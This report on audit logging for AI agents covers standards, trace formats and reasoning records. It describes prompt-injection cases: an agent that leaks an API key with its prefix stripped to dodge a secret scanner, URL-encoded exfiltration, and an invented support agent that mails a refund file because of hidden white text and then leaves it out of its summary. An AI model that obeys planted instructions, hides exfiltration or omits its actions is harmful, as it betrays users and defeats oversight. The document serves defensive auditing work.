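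**AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053).** An attacker who can steer an agent can use its tools. MITRE describes a laboratory test of Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude model in response to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers planted a prompt disguised as a compliance review. Claude then used its file-reading tool to read a system file containing the program's environment settings, including a secret API key. It wrote out the key without the standard prefix, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it.

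Someone could spot the attack in a log that recorded the tool's argument, the path of that system file, but not in one that recorded only that the read tool ran successfully. The attack would be much harder to spot if the agent misused a tool with arguments it used every day, such as by looking up a customer record that nobody had asked for. The log would then also have to include the request that started the task, so that somebody could compare it with the tool call.

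**Exfiltration through agent tools (AML.T0086).** In the ChatGPT case, the researchers got the data out by having the model open web addresses they controlled. Each request encoded a character and its position, and the researchers reassembled the text from the requests their server received. A single request would look like an agent opening a web page, but a log of the full addresses in sequence would reveal the exfiltration.

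The victim's employer probably couldn't have kept it, because the requests came from OpenAI's infrastructure and would not have appeared in the logs of the victim's computer or company network. AML.M0024 tells organisations to log tool use but does not say what a deployer should do when the tool runs on the provider's servers.

Logs can reveal more than the 18 links cover. For example, MITRE does not link AML.M0024 to Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), in which an attacker runs up a victim's bill with excessive or expensive queries, though request and token counts would be an obvious place to look for it.

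### Connecting the threats to NIST's controls

A company may learn from ATLAS that an attack exists but not which control to implement. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report published by MITRE, connects attacks with controls in a framework that builds on NIST's standards and ATLAS. The framework is meant to help organisations identify AI-specific threats systematically when they select and assess security controls, so that the controls match the risk that AI adds to the particular system.

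Take the theft of data through an agent's tools. A company applying this approach to its email agent would first note that the agent can both read customer records and open web addresses. It could then select tool calls under AU-2, with the full address as additional content under AU-3(1), and have the scaffolding generate the records under AU-12. SI-4(18), on covert exfiltration, would cover the analysis of outbound traffic, and AC-6 would limit which records the agent can read. (This selection is an illustration and not taken from SAFE-AI.)

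The approach also makes it easier to check the explanation AU-2(d) requires of why the chosen events are adequate for investigations. For example, a company could write, "We log tool calls with their arguments because AML.T0086 would otherwise be invisible." But SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, and that October MITRE added six mitigations for agents, covering permissions, human approval, untrusted data and memory. A company using SAFE-AI for an agent needs to add the newer entries itself.

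NIST may eventually provide more of this guidance, but its plans don't yet give deployers anything to comply with. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change to help investigate AI incidents. The results could feed into SP 800-92, its guide to log management, and cover telemetry, the provenance of data and models, and forensic evidence. NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their intended task during training or evaluation.

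### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Broadly, these are systems in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The company's email agent would not normally count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company used it to rank job applicants.

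Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, single out Article 12 of the EU AI Act as the most explicit of the logging rules they discuss. It requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to supporting the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to letting the deployer monitor its operation.

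Article 12 does not list the fields that most systems must log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not require keeping the input from searches that found no match, so an investigator looking into a missed match may have no image to examine.

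Whether a language model's prompts count as "events" is open to interpretation under Article 12, as it is under SP 800-53. The article's purposes suggest that logs should include at least some of the text. A provider could hardly monitor a hiring assistant for unfair rankings if the log showed only that the assistant had processed 200 applications.

Article 12 covers what the system must be able to record. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

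With a hosted hiring assistant, the provider and the employer would each have to keep the part of the evidence they control, but none of these three articles requires a shared identifier for matching the two parts. Six months may also be too short, because a rejected applicant who starts asking questions in the eighth month could find that both companies have lawfully deleted their logs.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

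ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, should fill in some of the missing detail. It was still a draft in 2025, so a company writing a log format needs to check whether the final version is out. Under the Act, following the final version would create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 12 only if it were a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal.

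### The Singapore Consensus on auditability

The May 2026 meeting in Singapore produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The third is auditability, which Bengio and colleagues define as requiring that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

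Their list for agent developers includes inputs, tool calls with parameters, outputs and outcomes, most of which AML.M0024 also covers. It also includes reasoning traces, which should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Neither ATLAS nor the EU Act's logging articles ask for rejected plans.

Such a record could be valuable. If the email agent considered asking the employee for approval and decided against it, a log of its actions would look the same as if it had never considered asking. But developers can only log what the model writes down, and a model may drop a plan without writing anything about it. The influence of retrieved information is even harder to record, because a log can show that a document was in the context window when the model made a decision, but not that the document caused the decision.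 Google is more cautious in the guidance that Bengio and colleagues cite, and asks for intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible".

The principle is clearer than ATLAS about who is responsible for what. Agent developers build the logging and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers configure the logging, protect the records against tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the agents' audit trails coherent.

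A separate principle, traceable identity, expands on ATLAS's brief request for the agent's identity. Investigators should be able to establish which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. This is difficult when software creates agents for a single task and deletes them minutes later, so the report suggests giving such agents short-lived credentials. It also notes that OpenAI cryptographically signs its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that the receiving site can verify their origin. The signature identifies the agent, but not necessarily the person who gave it the task.

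Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. That goes further than the passages they quote, none of which mentions tamper-evidence. Article 12 requires automatic recording, a Chinese framework requires operators of large models to log system and user activity, and the OECD's principles call for records that allow analysis of a system's outcomes. The Consensus is also not binding, and the companion report draws on what leading developers say about their own practices, so the Consensus is better evidence of what experts want from a log than of what companies keep.

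| Text | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AML.M0024 | Voluntary advice | Inputs and outputs; for agents, also intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and identity | Format, retention, protection, who reads the records, whether reasoning traces count |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | Voluntary framework | Controls selected to match AI-specific threats | Threats to agents that ATLAS added after April 2025 |
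| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic recording of relevant events; logs kept for at least six months | Whether prompts count as events; how to match the provider's and deployer's logs |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft in 2025 | A common approach to logging events in AI systems | Whether compliance will count as meeting Article 12 |
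| Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues | Voluntary principles | Full tool calls, outcomes, reasoning traces, rejected plans, protection against tampering | Retention period; how to record reasoning that the model never writes down |

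## What to record and where to capture it

NIST and MITRE leave the format of an AI system's records to the organisation that keeps them, so a deployer has to decide which fields each record needs and which software will write it. A poor choice may go unnoticed until an attack, because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary-looking steps. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue, sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address and deletes the project's history. In this scenario, the logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate.

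### Six records from one support request

An invented example of a similar attack shows what fuller records would contain. Maria, who works in customer support for a furniture retailer, asks the company's AI support agent to summarise a customer's email about a late sofa. Below the complaint, the email contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the company's file of pending refunds to an outside address.

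The agent's software fetches the email and passes it to the model. The model requests the mail tool, with the refund file attached. A filter checks the message and allows it, and the tool sends it. The model then gives Maria an accurate summary of the complaint but doesn't mention the file.

| Record | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:07.1 | Task starts | User Maria; session 7731; support agent, version 4.2; permission to read the support inbox and send mail |
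| 2 | 10:02:07.4 | Software fetches the email | Message 8841, from an outside sender; full text, including the white type |
| 3 | 10:02:07.9 | First model call | Model and settings; system prompt; Maria's request; the email, marked as external; output: a request to send refunds.csv to the outside address |
| 4 | 10:02:10.2 | Filter checks the message | Filter version 12; verdict "allowed"; checked the body but not the attachment |
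| 5 | 10:02:10.3 | Mail tool runs | Recipient, subject, body and attachment; no approval required under mail policy 9; result: accepted, with the mail server's message number |
| 6 | 10:02:11.0 | Second model call | The earlier input plus the mail tool's result; output: the summary that Maria saw |

Records 2 to 6 also contain the number of record 1, which ties them to Maria's task. The records of the first model call, the filter check and the mail tool's run share a separate identifier for the tool call.

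### What each field is for

The first record of the task identifies Maria, the agent and the session. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five parties whose authority can be involved in an action: the person who made the request, the organisation that deployed the agent, the main agent, any agents it starts, and the tool that acts. If the log didn't name Maria, the company might have to question everyone who uses the support inbox. The session number matters because the context window can hold earlier messages from the same conversation, so harmful text may arrive several requests before the agent acts on it.

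The company also needs to record the agent's version, the model's exact name and the settings. After the leak, it will need to know which other runs used the same combination and whether the current version has the same weakness. The log should contain both the model name the agent requested and the one the provider returned, because the provider may assign a general name to a different model next month.

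The input to the first model call is the largest field and probably the most important. The system prompt, Maria's request and the email should be separate entries, each with its source. If the software stored them as a single block of text, an investigator would find the instruction to send the file but could not tell whether Maria or the customer wrote it, and so whether to treat Maria as a suspect or as the victim of an attack.

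*Authorization Architectures* separates the chain through which people delegate authority to an agent from the paths by which content reaches it. An inbox belongs to both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can send messages to it. A log that covers only permissions would show that the agent was allowed to open an email, but not what the email said.

The log should keep the email's text both as it arrived and as the model received it. Somebody may delete the original before the investigation, and the agent's software may have shortened the text or converted its format. Any difference between the two versions may explain why a scan of the inbox missed the instruction.

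Model outputs help investigators distinguish the model's mistakes from software bugs. In the example, the first output contains the request to send refunds.csv. If the model had requested a different file, the investigator would look for a bug in the code that attached refunds.csv. The final output shows that the agent did not tell Maria it had sent the file, so she had no reason to raise the alarm. If the provider returns a reasoning trace, it belongs with these outputs, although its value as evidence is uncertain.

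The mail tool's arguments identify the recipient and the attachment, and the result shows whether the mail server accepted the message. But if staff update refunds.csv every day, an investigator cannot tell from these fields which customers' data left the company. The tool could also record the file's version number or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), so that the investigator can match the attachment to a backup.

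The software should write a record both before and after an action. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes this in a design pattern called the Action Audit Trail, which runs code before an action, after it and when it fails. If a mail tool sent a message and crashed before returning a result, a log written only on completion would not show the email. The pattern also records the tool's parameters, the model's decisions, timestamps and a link to the request that triggered the action. But in the paper's sample code, the entry written before an action contains only the time, the session, the function name and the phase, so a developer who copied it would learn that the mail function ran but not who received the mail.

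The record has to include permissions and approvals as they stood when the agent acted. Administrators tend to tighten an agent's permissions after an incident, so anyone who later checks the current settings may wrongly conclude that the agent broke a rule. In the example, mail policy 9 let the agent send the message without approval, so the company needs to change the policy. If Maria had approved the message, the record would need to contain the recipient and attachment she saw. An entry with only "Approved by Maria" would not rule out that the agent changed the attachment afterwards.

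A filter's verdict belongs in the log even when the filter allows the action. If only blocked messages were logged, a missing entry could mean that the filter allowed the message, was switched off, or never received it. It is also useful to record the filter's version and what it checked. The filter in the example examined the body but not the attachment, so it could not have caught the leak.

Timestamps establish whether one event could have caused another. The model received the email before it requested the mail tool, so the email could have caused the request. But clocks on different machines can disagree. A mail server whose clock runs four seconds slow would appear to have sent the file before the agent read the email. The links between records are a safer guide to order, while timestamps are better for measuring how long an action took or finding events on systems that have no links.

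A support agent may handle dozens of tasks in the same second, so the log needs an identifier for each task. That identifier groups Maria's six records but does not show which of her two model calls led to the email. The tool call's identifier links the email to the right model call, because it appears in both the model's output and the record of the tool's run.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

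Deployers can take the names for most of these fields from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. The conventions define standard spans and attributes (the named fields attached to a span) so that different products can describe the same event in the same way. They are still changing. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, they now have their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. The conventions still had the status "Development" then, and had not been officially released by 21 August.

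OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows that VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, already produces a nested set of spans for each agent run. For Maria's request, the top-level span would correspond to the start of the task, and fetching the email would be a tool or retrieval span. The filter check is harder to place because the OpenTelemetry text from April 2026, before the move, has no operation name for it. The newer conventions include an event for evaluation results. A deployer could use this event for filter verdicts, but its stated purpose is to carry evaluators' scores and explanations.

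OpenTelemetry assigns each attribute a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions leaves out opt-in attributes unless somebody turns them on.

| Field | In OpenTelemetry's text of April 2026 | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Conversation identifier | Required when available |
| User | No attribute in the lists for model and tool calls | None |
| Model | Model requested; model that responded | Required when available; recommended |
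| Settings | Seed; temperature | Required if the request has a seed; recommended |
| System prompt, input and output messages | One attribute for each | Opt-in |
| Retrieved documents and search query | One attribute for each | Opt-in |
| Tool name and call identifier | One attribute for each | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | One attribute for each | Opt-in |
| Permissions and approvals | No attribute in the lists for model and tool calls | None |

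With the default settings, the retailer's records of Maria's task would lack the hidden instruction, the recipient and the name of the file.

OpenTelemetry explains these defaults by noting that messages are often large and sensitive, and that storing them can be expensive, raise regulatory problems or require separate rules on who may read them. The defaults suit engineers looking for slow or failing requests, but a deployer who needs an audit log can easily miss the omissions because the trace looks complete on a dashboard.

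In VS Code Copilot, turning on content capture takes one setting, separate from the telemetry setting. Greptime (2026), a vendor's guide, shows that one line of code can add tracing to a Python program that uses OpenAI's models, but the developer must enable the capture of prompts and outputs separately. Greptime describes the OpenAI tracing library as the most mature one for generative AI, and notes that community libraries cover Anthropic and AWS Bedrock. Two agents in the same company may therefore produce records of different quality because they use models from different providers.

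A library that records model calls may not record what the tools do. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add records by hand where automatic ones are missing. If the retailer's own programmers wrote the mail function, the trace might show the model's request to send the file but not whether the message was sent.

Even with capture turned on, the log may not preserve the text of retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least each document's identifier and relevance score, but if somebody edits the document after the incident, the identifier leads to the new version. The messages sent to the model should include the text, but software may offer a way to truncate them, which could remove a hidden instruction at the end of a long email.

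For production systems with high volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The retailer could then let engineers see the traces while only a few investigators could open the emails. Many systems sample their traces, keeping only some to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends that the code that uploads content run whether or not the system keeps the span. The retailer could therefore end up with Maria's messages in storage and no span that refers to them. The upload code may also change the messages, for instance to redact personal data, and the span should then record the changed version. The log would differ from what the model received, so the code should at least mark where it removed something. In the April text, a common way of recording the references is still to be documented, so an investigator may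 need different instructions for each product.

OpenTelemetry asks existing products built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old field names by default and let operators switch to the new ones through a setting. Two products can therefore both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same thing. A search across the whole log for one name may then miss the agents that use the other.

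The most serious omission for accountability is a record of human approval. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions have no attribute for an approval decision and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. It argues that the designers had developers in mind, and that a compliance team looking for evidence of human oversight would find no suitable event. The lists for model and tool calls support this. A deployer can add its own fields for approvals and permissions, but other companies' software will not recognise them.

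### Capture inside the framework and at the boundary

The framework that runs the agent can record events itself, usually through wrappers that developers put around its functions. AgentTrace, a system covered in the survey by Wang and colleagues, wraps an agent's public methods in Python and records their arguments and return values. Other software can also record events from outside the agent by intercepting what passes through a gateway, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) or the operating system.

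| Capture point | What it can record in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Maria's request, the email and its source, the model's outputs, the requested tool call | Programs that a tool starts; actions that bypass the framework |
| Gateway to the model | The full text of both model calls; the model that responded | Whether the mail tool ran; the source of a passage, unless the agent marked it |
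| Gateway to the tools | The recipient, the attachment's name, the result | The email that led to the request; often Maria's identity |
| Operating system | A program opening refunds.csv and connecting to the mail server | Who asked for the action; what a remote server did afterwards |

The framework has access to the most context, including which task is running and which text came from the customer. But it can record only what its developers thought to record. Yu notes that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently and scatter other safeguards, such as authorisation checks, across the code for individual tools. A programmer who adds a tool may forget to add its logging. Yu proposes defining the audit code once and attaching it to every function that needs it, which reduces this risk but still covers only functions inside the program.

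Suppose the support agent also had a tool that runs shell commands, and the hidden instruction was to run a script. The framework would record the command and its successful result. If the script opened a network connection and uploaded the refund file, the framework would not record the upload unless the script printed something about it. Logging at the operating system level could capture both the file access and the connection.

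AgentSight, another system in the survey, works at this level. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel when selected events occur. AgentSight's probes observe the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library, and its effects on the system at the kernel. This requires no changes to the agent and captures exchanges that a network sensor would record only in encrypted form, but it works only on machines the deployer controls. If the mail tool runs on another company's server, the retailer's operating system can record the connection to that company but not the final recipient.

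Gateways are easier to deploy across many agents because a company can send all model traffic through one gateway and get records even from an agent whose developers never added logging. Mishra and co-authors, whose work the survey also covers, place a shared gateway between agents and outside tools to connect delegated actions across systems. Agent-Sentry intercepts sensitive tool calls before they run, when software could also block them. But a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so the company has to prevent agents from connecting to models and tools directly.

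A company that can afford both should use both. The framework's records explain an action, and the boundary's records can be used to check whether the framework missed any. The retailer could compare the messages sent from the agent's mail account each day with the mail tool's records. A message with no matching record would point to a logging fault or an action that bypassed the framework. Records written outside the agent's process are also harder for a compromised agent to alter.

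### Joining the records, and how the links break

This comparison needs an identifier that appears in both sets of records. Engineers commonly use W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing trace identifiers from one program to the next. Its main field, traceparent, contains one identifier for the whole trace and another for the operation that made the request. If the receiving program copies both into its own records, those records become part of the same trace.

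The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, lets an agent send these identifiers with a request by putting traceparent in a field called _meta. If the retailer's mail tool ran on an MCP server, the server could use the identifier to link its own records to Maria's task. One search would then find both the customer's email and the server's record of sending the file.

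The server also has to record the identifiers it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, documentation for the Ruby version of the MCP software, guarantees that the identifiers reach the tool's code unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. If a developer skips this step, the server receives the identifier with every request but never records it.

The software may also support only some setups. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes an agent framework that adds the identifiers to outgoing tool calls. On the receiving side, its code covers only MCP servers that run in the same process as the agent, and it modifies private code in version 1.x of the MCP package. Version 2.x passes the identifiers on without these changes. An agent that uses version 1.x with a remote server sends the right identifiers, but the server's operator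 determines whether its records join the trace. An upgrade could break such modifications, so a deployer should test the link after changing versions.

Links between agents break in similar ways. Suppose the support agent had asked a separate refunds agent to send the file. If the refunds agent started a new trace, its log would show a request from the support agent, which it trusted, and the email it sent in response. The log would not include Maria or the customer's email. The support agent's log would show that its request for help was completed. Both logs would be accurate, but neither would connect the hidden instruction to the outside address.

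Wang and colleagues argue that a log must preserve which parties took part in an interaction and how they were related, as well as record both ends of it. Among the systems they review, the one by Mishra and co-authors keeps identifiers for each delegation, and one by Pathak and co-authors records the sending agent, the receiving agent and the chain of earlier steps. A single parent field may be too simple for this. *Authorization Architectures* notes that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so an action may result from requests by two agents. A record format that allows only one parent would omit one of them.

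Different organisations have less reason to share identifiers. An outside mail company may start a new trace for every customer request so that strangers cannot control the identifiers in its logs. It also has good reason not to treat traceparent as proof of origin, since anyone who learns the value can put it in another request. The company needs authentication to establish who made a request, and can use the trace identifier only to help find related records.

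The retailer can reduce its dependence on shared traces by keeping the identifiers that other organisations return. The mail server's message number, which the mail tool recorded, lets the retailer ask the mail company about one specific message. OpenTelemetry recommends also recording the identifier a model provider gives each response. These identifiers are useful even if the other company ignores traceparent, but only as long as it keeps its own records and agrees to search them.

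### What research systems and products leave out

Wang and colleagues compare logging systems on ten criteria. Three concern where a system observes the agent: across a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, and in communication between agents or components. Five concern what it records: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and token use, reasoning, and permissions. The last two are whether it captures data inside the agent's software and whether it intercepts data at the boundary.

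The criteria are fairly strict. A system gets no credit for recording inputs and results if it logs only identifiers, times and success codes, so OpenTelemetry's default settings would fail. Recording an agent's identity does not count as recording its permissions. But none of the criteria specifically requires recording the model's version, the source of each piece of text or the verdicts of safety filters. A system could meet all ten without the retailer being able to tell whether Maria or the customer wrote the instruction.

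The survey's main finding is that logs cover local operations better than reasoning, permissions or communication between agents, which matches the difficulties in the example. Wang and colleagues explain that software can observe an operation as it happens, but somebody has to expose the reasoning or attach the permissions to the action. Later analysis cannot fully recover what was left out. The survey describes a tool called Watson that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference, not a record of anything the agent wrote.

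Most systems capture events inside the agent's software, a smaller group captures them at the boundary, and only a few do both. The survey lists Agent-Sentry and a system by Vispute and co-authors as examples that do both. The lack of combined systems is a weakness because each method covers much of what the other misses.

These findings come from only some of the 90 studies, because Wang and colleagues classify each study as being about logging, organising logs or analysing them. The findings also cover only whether a system records a kind of information, not how reliably it does so in daily use.

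Commercial products can have logging gaps that their customers do not know about. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described one in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's documents, normally records the files it uses in an audit log. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it, the log did not show that Copilot had accessed the file. An employee planning to take confidential information to a competitor could have read it this way without leaving the usual evidence. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 but, according to Korman, did not plan to notify customers.

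A customer investigating a leak from before the fix therefore cannot treat a missing access record as proof that nobody read the file through Copilot. The fault would also have been hard to spot in the log, which contained many correct records of other accesses. A deployer can test for this kind of gap by planting a harmless file, asking the assistant about it in several ways and checking that each request leaves a record.

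## Recording the model's reasoning

After the leak, Maria's employer would want to know why the support agent sent refunds.csv to an outside address. The text the model wrote before it called the mail tool is the obvious place to look, but most companies that use a closed model cannot read it. Even when a company can read it, the text may not fully explain what the agent did.

### Four kinds of reasoning record

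People use the word "reasoning" for four different things in agent logs, and some are much better evidence than others.

A raw reasoning trace is the model's unedited intermediate text. In Maria's case it might include, "The email asks me to send the refund file to this address, so I'll do that before writing the summary." This would prove that the model had connected the hidden instruction with the mail tool before it acted. Each token a model writes can depend on all the earlier ones, so the sentence could have influenced the tool call, but the trace doesn't prove that it did. A trace that mentioned only the late sofa would prove even less, because the hidden instruction could still have caused the leak.

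A summary is a condensed version of the trace, written by the provider's software. It might read, "Reviewed the email and carried out the requested steps." That would be accurate but would merge Maria's request with the attacker's. An investigator who finds no sign of the attack in a summary can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the software left it out.

A requested rationale is text that the deployer's software prompts the agent to write, for instance in a "reason for this action" field on every tool call. The agent might write, "Sending the refund file as requested." The field records how the agent described its action at the time, which may differ from why it acted. The main advantage of a requested rationale is that the deployer controls its timing and format.

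Inferred reasoning is what a person or program later concludes about why the agent acted, based on its inputs and actions. If the outside address appears in the customer's email and in no other input, and the agent sent the file there seconds after reading it, the email almost certainly prompted the action. This inference is better evidence than the rationale because it doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. It is still an inference, so the log should record who or what made it.

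In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count a system as recording reasoning if it keeps plans or rationales that the agent explicitly exposed during the run. Prompts, responses and actions alone don't count. The criterion excludes reasoning inferred afterwards, but a full raw trace and a one-line rationale would both meet it. A buyer who reads that a product "captures reasoning" should therefore ask which kind, and a log format should have a field that identifies the kind recorded.

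### What deployers can read

Customers never receive Claude's raw reasoning trace, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. They can receive a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the developer has to request the summary. The response also includes a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software sends the signature back unchanged with later requests so that Claude can continue from where it stopped.

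OpenAI had a similar arrangement in June 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens but reports how many the model used. It returns a summary only on request and can supply the reasoning in encrypted form. Each reasoning step from Google's models contains an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which may be empty, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says developers have to return the signatures in later requests.

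A deployer can record much more of the reasoning of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can log everything the model writes. Some deployers instead pay another company to run such a model for them. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that serve its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw trace unless the customer's request excludes it.

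| Models | Raw trace | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from Anthropic | Never | Yes, but newer models return it only on request | Yes |
| Hosted models from OpenAI, June 2026 | No | On request | On request |
| Gemini, from Google | Not among the fields of a reasoning step | Optional; may be empty | Always |
| gpt-oss, served by another company | By default | Not needed | Not needed |

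A model may not return a reasoning summary even when one is requested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found up to 80% of Astra's summaries missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring based on summaries if it continued after release. Users had described a similar problem with an older OpenAI model in a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. Someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff replied that the omission was expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools, as almost every request from an agent does.

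A deployer following the recommendation in MITRE's AML.M0024 to log "intermediate steps" can record the sequence of model calls and tool calls, but if the model is closed, it cannot record the full reasoning between them. In that case, only the provider could keep the complete traces that the Singapore Consensus calls for.

The deployer should turn on reasoning summaries and record why any are missing. When Claude skips reasoning on a simple request, Anthropic returns no reasoning block. When the model reasons but summaries are off, Anthropic returns a block with empty text and a signature. The log must keep these empty blocks for software to tell the two cases apart. The log should also keep the settings, although they may not match what happened, because Anthropic's service can silently disable reasoning if a developer's software changes the setting partway through a task. With OpenAI's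 models, a high count of reasoning tokens and no summary would show that the model wrote reasoning that the deployer never saw.

The encrypted blocks are also worth keeping, because a log without them is missing part of the model's input. Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature and put the earlier reasoning back into the context window, but the deployer cannot read it. An investigator can use a stored block only if the provider agrees to decrypt it, so a deployer who expects to need the traces would have to negotiate this before an incident.

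Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer does not reliably get around the restriction. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the response. A request to fill in a field labelled "purpose of this email" is probably less likely to be refused than an instruction to reproduce every thought, but the deployer needs to test it on the model it uses.

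### Can saved states replace a record of reasoning?

Many agent frameworks save a checkpoint after every step so that an interrupted run can resume. Vispute and Kadam (2026) argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* that these checkpoints are generally not enough to work out the agent's reasons later.

The two authors, who work on cloud infrastructure at Oracle, define the saved state at a step as the message history, the framework's internal values and the records of tool calls. They define the reasoning at that step as why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result, how that conclusion changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following. They claim that unless the system captures this reasoning as the agent works, nobody can faithfully reconstruct it from the saved states in a standard form that allows comparison across runs.

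The paper's example is an agent that investigates failing database connections. In one run, it checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, because it is going through the infrastructure layer by layer. In another, it checks the listener because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. Both runs produce the same tool call and saved state. The tool then reports that two machines are fine and that the third has no listener. The saved state contains this result but may not contain the agent's conclusion that the missing listener explains the failures, or its decision to abandon the original plan and investigate the third machine.

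Vispute and Kadam's argument depends heavily on the requirement for a standard form. They acknowledge that extracting reasoning from saved states is logically possible, but they want to answer questions such as how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, across thousands of investigations. Inconsistently worded free text is a poor basis for that. Somebody investigating a single leak doesn't need comparable fields, and Vispute and Kadam concede that a human reading a checkpoint can infer what the agent was doing.

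The listener example also works only if the agent never wrote its reason down or the system did not save it. Vispute and Kadam define the saved state to include the full text of every model response. If the agent had written, "The error code points to the listener", the two runs would have different states, and a reader could tell them apart. With closed models, the system usually cannot save the agent's reason in readable form. Vispute and Kadam assume that no information is hidden from the investigator, so for most commercial deployments the problem is worse than they claim.

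Saved states are enough to establish what the agent did or what information it had. They may also explain an action with only one plausible cause, as in Maria's case, where the attacker's address came from one email. They are not enough to show whether the agent considered asking Maria for approval and decided against it. They are also poor evidence of why the agent took an ordinary action with several possible motives, such as checking the listener.

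Vispute and Kadam propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent records its intent, observation and inference at every step. The agent also records each version of its plan with the reason for the revision, and a final verdict with a confidence score. This makes runs comparable and lets the deployer check some of the entries over time. For example, the deployer could measure how often human experts disagree with the agent's low-confidence verdicts, or check whether agents that report ruling out a network fault actually run network checks.

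Recording an agent's account of its intent doesn't make the account more accurate. The authors object to extracting intent from saved messages partly because a stated intent may be a rationalisation, but the same is true of their own intent field. They acknowledge this, and add that an agent may fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They argue that medical notes and legal opinions are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is partly fair, but a doctor can be questioned about a note and may face consequences for falsifying it. The evidence for the design is also thin so far, since it comes from a preliminary deployment on one production agent. The authors say validation across other workloads is ongoing.

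### How faithful the traces are

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they add something to the input that should affect the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Often it did not.

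Newer work mostly measures monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect particular behaviour from the records it is given. This standard is less demanding, because a trace that omits half of the model's reasons can still be monitorable if it includes the reason relevant to that behaviour.

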